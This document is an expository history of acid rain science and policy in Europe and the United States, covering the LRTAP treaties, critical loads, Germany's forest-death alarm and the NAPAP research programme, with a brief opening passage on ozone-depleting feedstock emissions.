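A more lasting problem comes from the treaty's exemption for feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals used to make other chemicals. Governments allowed this use assuming that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions were much higher. *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration, gives their projection as 3.6 per cent between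 2024 and 2100. Without new measures, these emissions could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

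## Acid rain in Europe: treaties, forest damage and critical loads

Sulphur dioxide usually lasts only a few days in the atmosphere, and the wind determines which country suffers. Governments arguing about acid rain therefore had to settle whether there was any damage and whose emissions were causing it. It makes little difference where a factory releases CFCs, because they last for decades and spread through the whole atmosphere.

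Coal and oil contain sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide (SO₂) when they burn. Hydroxyl in the air then turns the gas into sulphuric acid (H₂SO₄) in three steps:

1. SO₂ + OH → HSO₃
2. HSO₃ + O₂ → SO₃ + HO₂
3. SO₃ + H₂O → H₂SO₄

Sulphur dioxide turns into sulphuric acid in the air, and hydrogen peroxide can make this happen faster inside cloud droplets. A wind of 30 kilometres an hour covers about 700 kilometres in a day, roughly the distance from Newcastle to southern Norway, and much of the sulphur therefore crosses a border before it comes down. Some of it falls in rain and snow, and some settles directly on leaves and soil. The total is called acid deposition, and nitrogen oxides from power stations and cars add to it.

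Calcium and magnesium in the soil neutralise the acid, but much of Scandinavia has thin soil over granite, which supplies little of either. Once the acid has washed out the calcium and magnesium, it starts to dissolve aluminium, which is poisonous to fish. Each one-point drop in pH means a tenfold increase in acidity. Salmon disappear at a pH of about 5.5, and below about 4.5 a lake supports little except white moss.

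### Sweden's case against its neighbours

In October 1967 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article accusing the nations of Europe of "insidious chemical warfare". He argued that rain and lakes had become more acid over the previous decade because of growing sulphur emissions across the continent. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) traces much of his evidence to a network of rain collectors that Hans Egnér set up in 1947 to study how the air fertilised crops. Scientists extended the network across Europe in the 1950s.

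Parts of the idea were much older. The English chemist Robert Angus Smith had used the term "acid rain" in 1872, and a Norwegian professor had suggested in 1927 that acid water was killing fish. Odén added the link between foreign emissions and acid in Scandinavian lakes, using records from many countries. According to *A chronology of global air quality*, much of the Swedish reaction was critical, partly because scientists still understood the atmospheric chemistry poorly.

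Sweden took the matter to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Members of its air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. Göran Persson, the Swedish delegate, reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents, and they agreed to look into it.

Eleven countries then measured sulphur in air and rain and modelled where it went. In 1977 the OECD concluded that emissions in one European country measurably affected the air in others, although people still disputed the amounts. The project also produced tables showing how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country. Negotiators called these tables "blame matrices". *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history by people who worked on the European treaties, includes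 a later matrix for 2000. That matrix attributes 13,300 of the 74,300 tonnes of sulphur that fell on Norway to Britain, and only 3,700 to Norway itself.

### A treaty with almost no cuts

Norway and Sweden wanted their neighbours to emit less sulphur, while the Soviet Union wanted a high-level European meeting on the environment, mainly for diplomatic reasons. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish negotiator, recalls that most Western governments had no urgent environmental aims either and regarded air pollution as a safe subject on which the two sides of the Cold War could keep talking.

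In November 1979, 34 governments and the European Economic Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. It committed them to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible". Most governments had made sure it would require little of them, and had defeated a Nordic attempt to provide for later agreements on emission cuts.

The convention gave a permanent role to EMEP, a monitoring programme that had begun in 1977 and extended the OECD's work to eastern Europe. Governments reported their emissions, stations measured what was in the air and rain, and centres in Oslo and Moscow calculated where the sulphur went. The Soviet Union would not share a detailed map of its emissions, because the map would have shown where its industry was. It agreed instead to calculate how much sulphur crossed each 150-kilometre stretch of its western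 border.

This monitoring made the convention a rule that produced evidence, although EMEP predated the treaty and would probably have continued in some form without it. A separate agreement in 1984 gave the programme long-term funding. Governments that had refused to cut emissions were now helping to document where their emissions went.

### The German forest alarm

West Germany had opposed the convention and showed little interest in Scandinavian fish. It changed its position in 1982 because of its own trees.

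Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, had spent years measuring what entered and left the soil of a forest in the Solling hills. He warned in 1980 that acid deposition was stripping the soil of nutrients and releasing aluminium, which would damage roots. In November 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported his prediction that the first large forests would die within five years and could no longer be saved. Newspapers printed photographs of dead spruce from the Ore Mountains, on the Czechoslovak border, and *Waldsterben*, or forest death, became a national issue.

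In surveys, the share of West German forest with visible damage rose from about 8 per cent in 1982 to 34 per cent in 1983 and 50 per cent in 1984, which seemed to confirm the prediction. But much of the increase may have come from closer inspection, because the first survey relied on reports from local forest offices, while teams inspected individual trees for the later ones. The 50 per cent also included trees that had lost only a little more than a tenth of their leaves or needles, which can happen to a healthy tree in a dry year.

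The alarm helped officials pass a rule they had been trying to introduce since the 1970s. In June 1983 West Germany limited large power plants to 400 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of exhaust gas. Existing plants had to comply by mid-1988 or close after a limited number of operating hours. Most operators installed scrubbers, which spray the gas with a limestone mixture and remove 80 to 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. The technology already existed, so the government could require it without knowing exactly what was wrong with the trees.

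The large forests did not die. From 1986 an international programme under the convention inspected about 130,000 trees a year on some 6,000 plots across Europe. It found thin crowns in many places. Drought, frost, insects, fungi and old age can all thin a crown, though, and researchers could not show that acid deposition was the main cause. A 1996 study for the European Forest Institute, led by Heinrich Spiecker, found that trees in much of Europe were growing faster than before.

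The claims from the early 1980s fared differently:

| Claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Large German forests would die within about five years | Wrong |
| Acid deposition was the main cause of thin crowns across Germany | Never established |
| Sulphur dioxide was killing spruce in the Ore Mountains | Correct, where power stations burned high-sulphur brown coal |
| Acid deposition was changing forest soils | Correct, and the soils recover slowly |
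| Acid deposition was killing fish in Scandinavia | Correct |
| Sulphur dioxide was corroding buildings | Correct |

The cuts don't explain why the forests survived the five years. When that period ended in 1986, many German plants had yet to install scrubbers and emissions in eastern Europe were still high. Better evidence was also available at the time from a Norwegian research programme that ran from 1972 to 1980. It had linked acid deposition to the loss of fish but found no significant effect on Norwegian forests. In *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*, Janetos recalls that when he joined the American research programme in the mid-1980s, scientists largely agreed about lakes, where a few sites had long and careful records, but disagreed about the cause of forest dieback, which had no such records.

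Ulrich's soil chemistry proved more accurate than his forecast, and Germany's scrubbers reduced real damage to lakes and buildings. But many voters and ministers supported the rule because they expected the forests to die, and the case for it would have been weaker in 1983 if they had known the forests would survive.

### Why 30 per cent

In June 1983 Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that every country in the convention cut its sulphur emissions by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Björkbom says the three countries mainly wanted to get negotiations started. The United States and Britain objected that the figure had no scientific justification, and he admits they were right.

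Calculating a justified figure would have required knowing where each country's sulphur landed, which EMEP could estimate, and how much acid the lakes and soils in each place could tolerate, which nobody had worked out. A uniform percentage also did not reflect geography, since a tonne of sulphur from northern England is far more likely to reach a Norwegian lake than a tonne from Portugal.

The 30 per cent figure suited the negotiators because it matched what available equipment could do. Dieter Jost, a West German delegate, recalls that a simple calculation persuaded officials in a single afternoon and evening at a conference in Munich in June 1984. It showed that fitting scrubbers to all of a country's power plants would, in most cases, cut its total emissions by about 30 per cent. The figure had no direct connection to the cut needed to protect lakes.

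A 30 per cent cut was also easy for the Soviet Union, which was already switching from coal and oil to natural gas. Valentin Sokolovsky, its chief negotiator, writes that existing plans would have cut sulphur in the European part of the country by at least 43 per cent. Hov and Grennfelt (2025), in *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy*, repeat Björkbom's suggestion that the Soviet Union also hoped to divide NATO by siding with the Nordic countries against Washington and London while Western governments were arguing about new American missiles. This is a plausible reading of the timing, but Björkbom presents it as his own inference.

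Twenty-one countries signed the sulphur protocol in Helsinki in July 1985, but Britain, Poland and the United States did not. Every country that joined met the target, and together they cut their emissions by more than half by 1993. It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed. France and others had already planned to replace coal and oil with nuclear power, industry collapsed in eastern Europe after 1989, and some countries outside the protocol made similar cuts.

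Willem Kakebeeke, a Dutch negotiator, lists scientific consensus among the conditions for a successful environmental treaty. Yet he concludes that media coverage of dying forests did more to bring about the first emission cuts than better information about effects, measures and costs. In 1985 scientists broadly agreed that sulphur crossed borders and harmed lakes, but they were still divided over whether air pollution was killing forests, the claim that did most to move governments.

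### Britain's resistance and the lake programme

Britain was one of western Europe's largest sources of sulphur dioxide and lay upwind of Scandinavia. Its Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that ran power stations in England and Wales, argued that cutting emissions might achieve little, because the air might contain too little hydrogen peroxide to turn all the sulphur dioxide into acid. Removing the excess would then not reduce the acid. The board also questioned whether acid rain had killed the fish. The Norwegian geologist Ivan Rosenqvist blamed changes in land use, arguing that as farmers stopped grazing and burning the hills, heather and trees grew back and made the soil more acid.

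In 1983 the electricity board and the National Coal Board gave £5 million for a five-year study of these questions, the Surface Waters Acidification Programme. Some people suspected that the industry was buying time, but the two boards handed control of the study to the Royal Society and the Norwegian and Swedish academies of science. John Mason, a former head of Britain's weather service, directed it. The makers of leaded petrol, by contrast, had obtained the right to approve what the Bureau of Mines published.

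The most persuasive evidence came from lake mud, which preserves the glassy shells of microscopic algae called diatoms. Different species thrive at different levels of acidity, so researchers could identify the shells in each layer and estimate how acid the lake had been when that layer formed. In many lakes in Scotland, Wales and Scandinavia, acidity had stayed fairly stable for thousands of years and then increased after about 1850. Soot from burning coal and oil appeared in the mud over the same period.

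Researchers also used the cores to test Rosenqvist's theory. Lakes had acidified even where land use had hardly changed, while similar lakes in the far north-west of Scotland, which received much less sulphur, had changed little. Other teams showed how aluminium from acid soils killed fish. The programme concluded in 1990 that acid deposition was the main cause of the recent acidification, and warned that soils had stored so much sulphur that some waters would take decades to recover.

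British policy had already begun to change. In September 1986, with the programme about half finished, the government approved scrubbers for three large power stations. In 1988 it accepted a European Community law that required it to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from existing large plants by 60 per cent between 1980 and 2003. The electricity board said new research had changed its mind, and early results from Norway and Scotland were available by then. Björkbom gives more weight to politics. Once the government had defeated the coal miners' strike of 1984–85, it was freer to restructure the energy industry, and power companies later turned to gas.

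Both explanations could be true. The research removed the board's best argument, and the defeat of the miners made it easier to act on the result. Still, opponents could not easily dismiss the study, because its result went against the sceptical industry that had paid for it and agreed to let others run it.

The programme's conclusion did not apply to every acid stream. The Swedish government paid for a large effort to treat northern streams with lime because it believed that pollution caused their bursts of acidity during high water. Laudon, Sponseller and Bishop (2021) write that many scientists objected in the 1990s that most of this acidity came from natural organic acids. Scientists had good evidence that sulphur had acidified many northern European lakes, but they still had to check whether it had acidified any particular one.

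### How much acid can a lake take?

A critical load is the amount of deposition an ecosystem can take without significant harm. Swedish officials and scientists developed the idea during the 1980s, after industry and negotiators asked for a better basis for emission cuts than a flat percentage. Many scientists were sceptical at first, because a single number leaves out much of an ecosystem's biology. In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base future negotiations on critical loads and asked each country to map its own.

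Scientists usually set a critical load using a chemical measure that stands in for the harm they want to prevent. For lakes, they use the water's remaining capacity to neutralise acid, because fish die when it runs out. For forests, they compare aluminium with calcium in the soil water, because too much aluminium can damage roots. The forest measure is weaker because it relies on the link between soil chemistry and tree health that proved hard to demonstrate in Germany.

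In the hills around an imaginary trout lake, rock releases enough calcium and other bases each year to neutralise 400 units of acid per hectare. The trout need 100 units of this capacity left in the water, so the critical load is 400 − 100 = 300 units. If a unit is the acid from 16 grams of sulphur, the lake can take 4.8 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year. It receives 800 units, so deposition exceeds the critical load by 500. A nearby lake on limestone might have a critical load of 2,000 units and need no protection.

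Closing 60 per cent of the gap means removing 300 of the 500 excess units. Suppose the acid comes mainly from two countries that each emit 200,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The lake's own country has already fitted scrubbers to most of its plants, so further cuts are expensive. The country upwind has not:

| | Upwind country | Lake's country |
|---|---|---|
| Acid removed at the lake per 1,000 tonnes cut | 1 unit | 2 units |
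| Cost per 1,000 tonnes cut | £1 million | £6 million |
| Largest practical cut | 150,000 tonnes | 150,000 tonnes |

If both countries cut emissions by 50 per cent, they remove the 300 units at a cost of £700 million. But removing a unit costs the upwind country £1 million and the lake's country £3 million. The cheapest plan is for the upwind country to cut as much as it can, 75 per cent, and for the lake's country to cut 37.5 per cent. This removes the same 300 units for £600 million. However, the upwind country pays £50 million more than under equal cuts to protect another country's lake, which explains why an efficient plan can be hard to negotiate.

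### The shared model and the 1994 protocol

Computer models made the same calculation for all of Europe. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War had started work on the main model, RAINS, in 1983 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. It combined EMEP's tables of where sulphur landed, maps of critical loads, and estimates of what each country would have to pay for further cuts. Negotiators also looked at results from two British-based models, which gave them some idea of how much the answers depended on the modellers' choices.

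Early results showed that no feasible set of cuts would bring deposition below the critical load everywhere. Governments then tried choosing their own targets, but an ambitious target in one country could impose large costs on its neighbours, and they gave up this approach in 1992. Norway suggested reducing the excess over the critical load by the same percentage in every square of the European map. The negotiators settled on 60 per cent and used the model to find the cheapest way to achieve it.

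Governments signed the *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) in Oslo that June, setting a different limit for each country. Relative to 1980 levels, Germany had to cut its sulphur emissions by 83 per cent by 2000, while Britain had to cut its emissions by 50 per cent by 2000 and 80 per cent by 2010. Portugal did not have to make any cut by 2000. Some governments had bargained for limits weaker than the model's recommended ones, and the protocol called for them to "make every effort" to accept tighter limits later.

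The 60 per cent figure was as much a political choice as the 30 per cent figure had been. Science could not determine how much damage to accept or how much the remaining cuts were worth. But negotiators could now see what each choice would protect and cost, and every country could check the data for its own territory. Sliggers and Kakebeeke report that uniform cuts giving ecosystems the same protection would have cost an estimated several billion euros more a year.

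The protocol's definition of a critical load includes the words "according to present knowledge", and its preamble says that governments should not postpone precautions for lack of full scientific certainty. The modellers found doubts about their own work harder to deal with. They tested how changes in the data affected the results, but in the history of the treaties they admit that few outsiders understood RAINS in detail. They also warn that working by consensus could create a "closed shop" in which dissenting views were seldom heard.

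Grennfelt and colleagues report that European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80 per cent since their peak around 1980 to 1990. The chemistry of many lakes has improved, though fish and other wildlife have been slower to return. Around 2000, large studies linked fine particles, including those that form from sulphur dioxide, to early deaths, and protecting human health replaced protecting lakes and forests as the main reason for new limits. Sweden had already estimated deaths from sulphur pollution in the study it presented to the United Nations in 1972.

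## Acid rain in the United States: ten years of research before the 1990 law

In 1985 most European governments promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent without having calculated how large a cut would protect their lakes. The United States refused to join them and funded research instead. Congress had created the ten-year National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980, and passed no law aimed at acid rain until 1990. The American experience is therefore a good test of the advice to do the research before regulating.

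Experts already agreed on much when the programme began. Seven North American and European assessments from 1976 to 1981 all described acid deposition as largely man-made and able to travel long distances. They broadly agreed that it was damaging lakes and streams, and the five that considered forests found insufficient evidence that it harmed them. They disagreed mainly about whether researchers could trace acid in one place to emissions in another. The European assessments concluded that this was possible, but none of the American ones did.

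Scientists also disagreed about whether the evidence was enough to justify a rule. Gene Likens and Herbert Bormann, ecologists who studied acid rain in New England, thought energy planners should take the damage into account even though data were scarce. In 1978 Ellis Cowling and three other university scientists told the White House that effective controls would be hard to design until researchers knew how much of the acid was sulphuric and how much was nitric. *The Debate Over Acid Precipitation*, a 1981 report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, described a similar split between environmental groups, which wanted tighter limits immediately, and coal and electricity companies, which wanted much more research.

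### What Congress asked for

After the oil crisis of 1979, the Carter administration wanted power stations to burn more American coal, which generally contained more sulphur than the fuels it would replace. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York, whose state had acid lakes in the Adirondack Mountains, pressed for a large study. Congress added one, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), to an energy bill that President Carter signed on 30 June 1980. Congress told NAPAP to identify the causes and effects of acid rain, and then actions that would limit the harm. It also hoped to get a single answer from a dozen agencies that had been competing for research money.

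Ronald Reagan became president the following January. His administration thought the science too uncertain to justify new controls, and some officials saw research as a useful way to postpone them. NAPAP's budget grew from $17 million in 1982 to $86 million in 1987. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987) reported that the EPA had provided about 60 per cent of the money. By 1991 the programme had spent more than $550 million, while Norway's eight-year study of the same problem had cost $16 million.

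From 1985 seven task groups coordinated the research:

| Task group | Lead agency |
|---|---|
| Emissions and control technology | Department of Energy |
| Atmospheric chemistry | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration |
| Atmospheric transport | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration |
| Deposition and air quality monitoring | Department of the Interior |
| Forests, crops and soils | Department of Agriculture |
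| Lakes, streams and aquatic life | EPA |
| Buildings and other materials | Department of the Interior |

NAPAP previously had ten groups, one of which was responsible for turning the results into advice. It abolished that group in 1985 and gave its work to the director. By then the programme had spent $6.7 million on assessment, about 5 per cent of its budget, and had published nothing from that work. GAO also found that the programme had cut back its research on economic effects, which the law required it to evaluate. The agencies and their scientists mostly wanted to do new research, and nobody in the White House was pressing them for conclusions.

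### The Nierenberg panel

The White House sought advice elsewhere. In 1980 the United States and Canada had set up joint scientific working groups to prepare for a treaty on air pollution. David Schindler (1992), a lake ecologist at the University of Alberta, recalls in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* that little-known junior scientists replaced the experienced American members after Reagan took office. He adds that the two countries could not agree on a summary in 1983, so each wrote its own for the report.

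In 1982 the White House science office asked William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, to chair a panel reviewing the groups' work. Nierenberg chose every member except Fred Singer, a physicist whom the White House selected, according to LitCharts' study guide to *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. His choices included Likens and Sherwood Rowland, one of the chemists who had first warned about CFCs.

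The panel concluded that acid rain was a serious problem and that the government should start reducing emissions. Singer wrote a separate appendix arguing that the evidence did not yet justify this, and readers could see that the appendix was his own opinion. But he also wrote to the chairman of a House committee, and LitCharts notes that the letter would have made the panel look deeply divided, although the split was eight to one.

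The dispute over the panel's own summary is harder to resolve. *In which I encounter a "Merchant Of Doubt"* (Kastens, 2011), an essay by a scientist who had trained at Scripps, repeats panel members' claim in the book that Nierenberg softened the executive summary after they had approved it, without telling them. A reply below the essay, evidently by Nierenberg's son, called the episode "unfortunate" but pointed out that the panel had publicly recommended cuts a year earlier and did so again in its final report.

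Nierenberg's relatives had made a similar defence in *Nature*. Oreskes and Conway (2010), in *Difference between interim and final acid-rain reports*, replied that the family was relying on the interim report, and that documents from the White House and Nierenberg's own papers show how he weakened the final one. Both sides could be right about the text. According to a passage of the book that the blog Scepticwatch (2012) reprints, Singer's appendix contradicted the executive summary. The summary must therefore still have favoured controls, even if Nierenberg had softened it.

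The panel's report led to no new controls. In December 1984 GAO (1984) advised Congress that scientific information alone could not determine whether to act or wait. Legislators would have to weigh the risk of avoidable damage against the risk of paying for controls that proved unnecessary. The following year seven researchers, including Likens and Schindler, tried to show that the experts agreed more than politicians supposed. *Is There Scientific Consensus on Acid Rain?* (Driscoll, Galloway and colleagues, 1985) compiled excerpts from six government reports and concluded that there was a broad consensus about the damage.

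### The 1987 summary

J. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist who had run research at the timber company Weyerhaeuser, was appointed director of NAPAP in September 1985. He rewrote the draft of the first assessment, which came out two years late, on 17 September 1987. According to its executive summary, "some" lakes in sensitive regions appeared to have acidified. The assessment predicted no abrupt change in lakes, crops or forests at current pollution levels. Canada's environment minister, Tom McMillan, called it "voodoo science".

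Much of the dispute was about how acidic a lake had to be to count as damaged. NAPAP's summary classed a lake as acidic if its pH was below 5. Earlier studies in Scandinavia and North America had found that species began to disappear below pH 6, where water is a tenth as acidic as at pH 5. Schindler's team had acidified a Canadian lake from pH 6.5 to 5.05, and it lost roughly a third of its species. NAPAP's standard would count that lake as undamaged, but would count a bog lake as damaged even if its pH had always been below 5.

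Kulp, in *Acid Rain*, a 1990 article for a magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute, gives the results of NAPAP's lake survey for both thresholds:

| Region | Lake area below pH 5 | Lake area below pH 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adirondacks | 2% | 10% |
| Northeast | 1% | 6% |
| Upper Midwest | 0% | 2% |
| Southern Blue Ridge | 0% | 0% |
| Mountainous West | 0% | 0% |

Moving the threshold by one point makes the problem in the Adirondacks appear five times as large with the same measurements. The survey also left out lakes smaller than four hectares.

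Critics had similar complaints about the choice of dates. The summary noted that sulphur dioxide emissions in 1985 were about the same as in the late 1920s. McMillan replied that it could equally have reported an increase of more than 200 per cent since 1900. Both comparisons were accurate. Leaving out studies of Adirondack lake sediments was harder to defend. These studies showed that lakes had become more acid during the twentieth century, and scientists had already presented the results at international meetings.

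Kulp was only partly responsible for the mild wording. The participating agencies reviewed every chapter. When the next draft of the chapter on lakes included changes from the EPA, the Department of Energy objected to them. It did not want the text to refer to "most" lakes, or even "many". One contributor to the chapter later said that he didn't much care which word they used, because neither agency was exactly wrong. But the choice might have mattered a great deal to a politician who read only the summary.

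### Kulp and Schindler

Kulp resigned after the criticism, but he defended his conclusions. He argued that most lakes had already adjusted to the acid. Rain and streams replace the water in a typical north-eastern lake several times a year, and emissions had stayed in roughly the same range for fifty years, so the lakes would not get much worse. He also said that crops had grown normally under artificial rain ten times as acidic as actual rain, and that the only forests acid rain might be harming were red spruce at high altitude.

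Kulp then compared this damage with the cost of preventing it. Restoring every fishless lake in the Adirondacks would be worth $1 million to $13 million to anglers, and he put the national figure at no more than about $100 million. The bill before Congress would cost $4 billion to $7 billion a year. He preferred to set very strict standards for new power stations and make old ones clean up or close after 40 years. He thought new technology would make this almost free.

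Kulp's claims about crops were well supported, and his claims about forests were largely right. His case about lakes was weaker, because a lake that has stopped getting worse may already have lost its fish, and people who never fish may still value a living lake. He also left out Canada, where Schindler reported hundreds of thousands of acidified lakes. Some of the acid there came from American power stations.

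Schindler was just as severe about the research programme. He thought it contained some very good science, "but not 570 000 000 dollars worth", and could not identify a single breakthrough. He complained that it had run almost no long-term studies, although the speed of acidification was one of the main things in dispute. Neither man was a neutral judge, because Kulp was defending his own report and NAPAP had refused to fund American scientists who wanted to join experiments by Schindler's group.

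James Mahoney, who replaced Kulp, opened the work to outside review and printed the criticisms in the drafts. Under him, NAPAP accepted that damage begins below pH 6. Its researchers attributed 75 per cent of the acidic lakes and 47 per cent of the acidic streams in the eastern United States to acid deposition. These findings were close to what Schindler and other critics had been saying, but Schindler thought the new summary again understated the damage the research had shown.

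### Who voted before the findings came out

By the time NAPAP finished its work, Congress had nearly finished the law:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 | President George H. W. Bush proposes a law to cut sulphur dioxide by 10 million tons a year |
| 3 April 1990 | The Senate passes its version |
| 23 May 1990 | The House of Representatives passes its version |
| 27 July 1990 | NAPAP releases its main findings |
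| 26–27 October 1990 | Both chambers approve the final text |
| 15 November 1990 | Bush signs the Clean Air Act Amendments |
| 1991 | NAPAP publishes its full Integrated Assessment |

"Acid Test," an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, blames the EPA for delaying the findings, which it says were ready in 1989. The findings appeared almost four months before Bush signed the law, though the article claims they appeared long after. Legislators had time to read them before the final votes, but few showed any interest. One committee held a hearing on the results, and Moynihan was the only senator who came.

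Expert opinion about lakes had changed little since 1980, so new science does not explain why a law passed in 1990 after so many bills had failed. Kulp attributed the earlier failures to Reagan's opposition and to regional fights over who would pay and whose coal mines would suffer. Bush had campaigned as an environmentalist, and his bill let power companies trade emission permits, which lowered the expected cost.

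In his evaluation *NAPAP*, Milton Russell of the University of Tennessee judged that the programme's influence on the law was "virtually nil". He blamed its neglect of assessment, its slow and poor communication, and politicians who wanted a law more than a full explanation of the issues. He still considered the programme a long-term scientific success.

"Virtually nil" is fair for the official reports but probably too harsh for the programme as a whole. Some of its modelling tools informally influenced the legislation. Independent scientists who told Congress the evidence was sufficient relied partly on research NAPAP had funded. Its lake survey became more useful after 1990 because it gave researchers a record of the water before emissions were cut.

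Peterson and Shriner (2004), in *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface*, identify other lasting effects. The forest programme sent its first major report to 17 reviewers, then wrote a 60-page account of how it had handled their comments. Forest Service researchers later adopted similar methods. Peterson and Shriner worked for the Forest Service, and Schindler rated the same forest research as weak, but the programme may still have improved how the agency checks its work even if it discovered little about trees.

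### Edward Krug's dissent

Edward Krug, a soil scientist who worked on NAPAP, questioned whether acid rain was the main cause of acidic lakes. In a 1983 article in *Science*, he and Charles Frink argued that soil and vegetation could matter as much or more. Loggers had cut and burned many Adirondack forests around 1900, which made the soil less acidic and the lakes better for trout. After logging stopped in 1915, the forests grew back and the soil became acidic again. Krug also pointed to Florida, which had the most acidic lakes in the country but less acid rain than the Northeast.

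Ivan Rosenqvist had made much the same argument in Norway, and researchers tested it the same way, by examining algae remains in lake mud. Scientists from the electricity industry's research institute began the American study and later joined NAPAP. They found that most of the naturally more acidic Adirondack lakes had acidified further during the twentieth century. The timing matched acid rain, not changes in land use.

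Krug was still partly right, because if acid deposition explained 75 per cent of acidic lakes in the East, something else explained the other 25 per cent, including many in Florida. But Reason goes too far in saying that his theories had become the scientific consensus by 1990, since NAPAP's final results contradict him on the Adirondacks.

The EPA disputed Krug's science and also questioned his credibility. On 30 December 1990, Krug argued on the television programme *60 Minutes* that acid rain was not a crisis. Within days William Rosenberg, the agency's head of air pollution, wrote to the producer that Krug was "on the fringes" of environmental science. The EPA then circulated a document that described his credibility as limited and quoted anonymous reviews of a report he had written for the Department of Energy. According to *Reason*, the EPA had secretly commissioned these reviews after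 the report had passed peer review, and had chosen only scientists who disagreed with him.

In April 1991 Rosenberg apologised to Krug in writing. An EPA spokesman later called the document "unfortunate" and said that Rosenberg had not read his letter carefully. The magazine opposed the new law and told the story from Krug's side, but the apology and the spokesman's comments support its account of the attack. Its suggestion that the EPA ruined Krug's career has less support. Krug failed to win grants and lost the chance of an EPA job when the agency cancelled the position, but the article does not show why.

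Scientists on the other side also reported pressure. Schindler wrote that politicians had tried to silence critics of the 1987 summary with threats of defamation suits and cuts to their funding. As a foreigner, he faced complaints through diplomatic channels.

### What the law cost and what it achieved

The law aimed to cut power-station emissions of sulphur dioxide to 8.95 million tons a year, about half their 1980 level. Each power station received permits to emit a set amount and could sell any it did not use. For example, a station that could remove a ton for $150 could do so and sell the spare permit to one that would have to spend $600, and both would gain at any price in between.

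The 2005 *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* found that emissions from power stations had fallen by 35 per cent between 1990 and 2002, at a much lower cost than expected. That year the economists Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated that the programme would cost about $3 billion a year by 2010. This was below Kulp's range of $4 billion to $7 billion, even though their estimate included controls on nitrogen oxides. Trading accounted for only part of the savings. Cheaper rail transport had also made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable for many power stations, so they did not need the expensive scrubbers that Kulp had expected.

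The emission cuts under the 1990 law also helped show whether acid deposition falls in proportion to emissions, which earlier research had not settled. Kulp had predicted that it would not, and that halving emissions would reduce deposition by only about 30 per cent. NAPAP had spent millions of dollars on a computer model of how pollution travels and turns into acid, but did not finish it in time to influence the law. Between 1990 and 2002, sulphur dioxide emissions from all sources fell by 32 per cent, while the sulphate in rain and snow fell by 25 per cent in the Southeast, 35 per cent in the Midwest and 40 per cent in the Northeast. These figures leave out nitrates and dry deposition, so they are not an exact test of Kulp's forecast, but they suggest that sulphur in rain falls roughly in line with emissions.

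Some Adirondack lakes began to recover, though NAPAP warned that others would stay acidic even if power stations emitted no sulphur dioxide. By the time of NAPAP's report, lakes accounted for only a small part of the measured benefit. Chestnut and Mills estimated the total benefit at about $122 billion a year by 2010, mostly from preventing illness and early death.

Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe deep into their lungs. Kulp knew about these particles but discussed them mainly as a cause of haze. He judged the health effects of acid in the air to be "not very significant", because volunteers in experiments had reacted only to concentrations at least a hundred times higher than normal. Such experiments are too short and involve too few people to detect a small increase in the risk of death among millions who breathe polluted air for decades.

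Researchers found that increase by following large groups of people for years. In 1993 the Harvard Six Cities study reported that, among about 8,000 adults, death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The $122 billion depends on the value one places on preventing an early death and the share of the harm one attributes to sulphate rather than other particles. The benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimate were ten times too high.

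NAPAP missed the largest benefit of the policy it was meant to inform, which was less harm to people's lungs. Its 1987 assessment included a chapter on health and visibility, but none of its seven task groups specialised in human health. Congress had asked about acid rain, and the agencies had organised the research around the places where acid rain lands. A few more years of the same research might have improved the figures for lakes without revealing the larger benefit to health.

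### Did the research deepen the dispute?

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that this kind of disappointment is normal. He thinks nature is complicated enough for each side in a controversy to find sound evidence for its position, which he calls an "excess of objectivity". More research gives both sides more facts to choose from. Scientists' training also affects which facts seem important to them. Molecular biologists, for example, may notice the intended benefits of genetically modified crops, while ecologists look for unintended effects.

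Sarewitz compares such disputes to the American presidential election of 2000, which depended on a few hundred votes in Florida. Experts could have studied ballot design and faulty voting machines for years and still needed a rule about which ballots to count. The courts settled the election in 36 days without establishing the exact number of votes. In his view, people should likewise argue openly about their values and settle those disputes politically before expecting science to help.

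Sarewitz's theory fits much of what happened with NAPAP. Kulp and Schindler could use the same lake survey and reach opposite conclusions about whether the country had a serious problem. Kulp, a geochemist, looked for a stable balance between rain and lake water, while Schindler, an ecologist, counted missing species. The EPA and the Department of Energy could argue over "some" and "many" without disputing any measurement, and more data would not have settled how many dead lakes justified spending a billion dollars.

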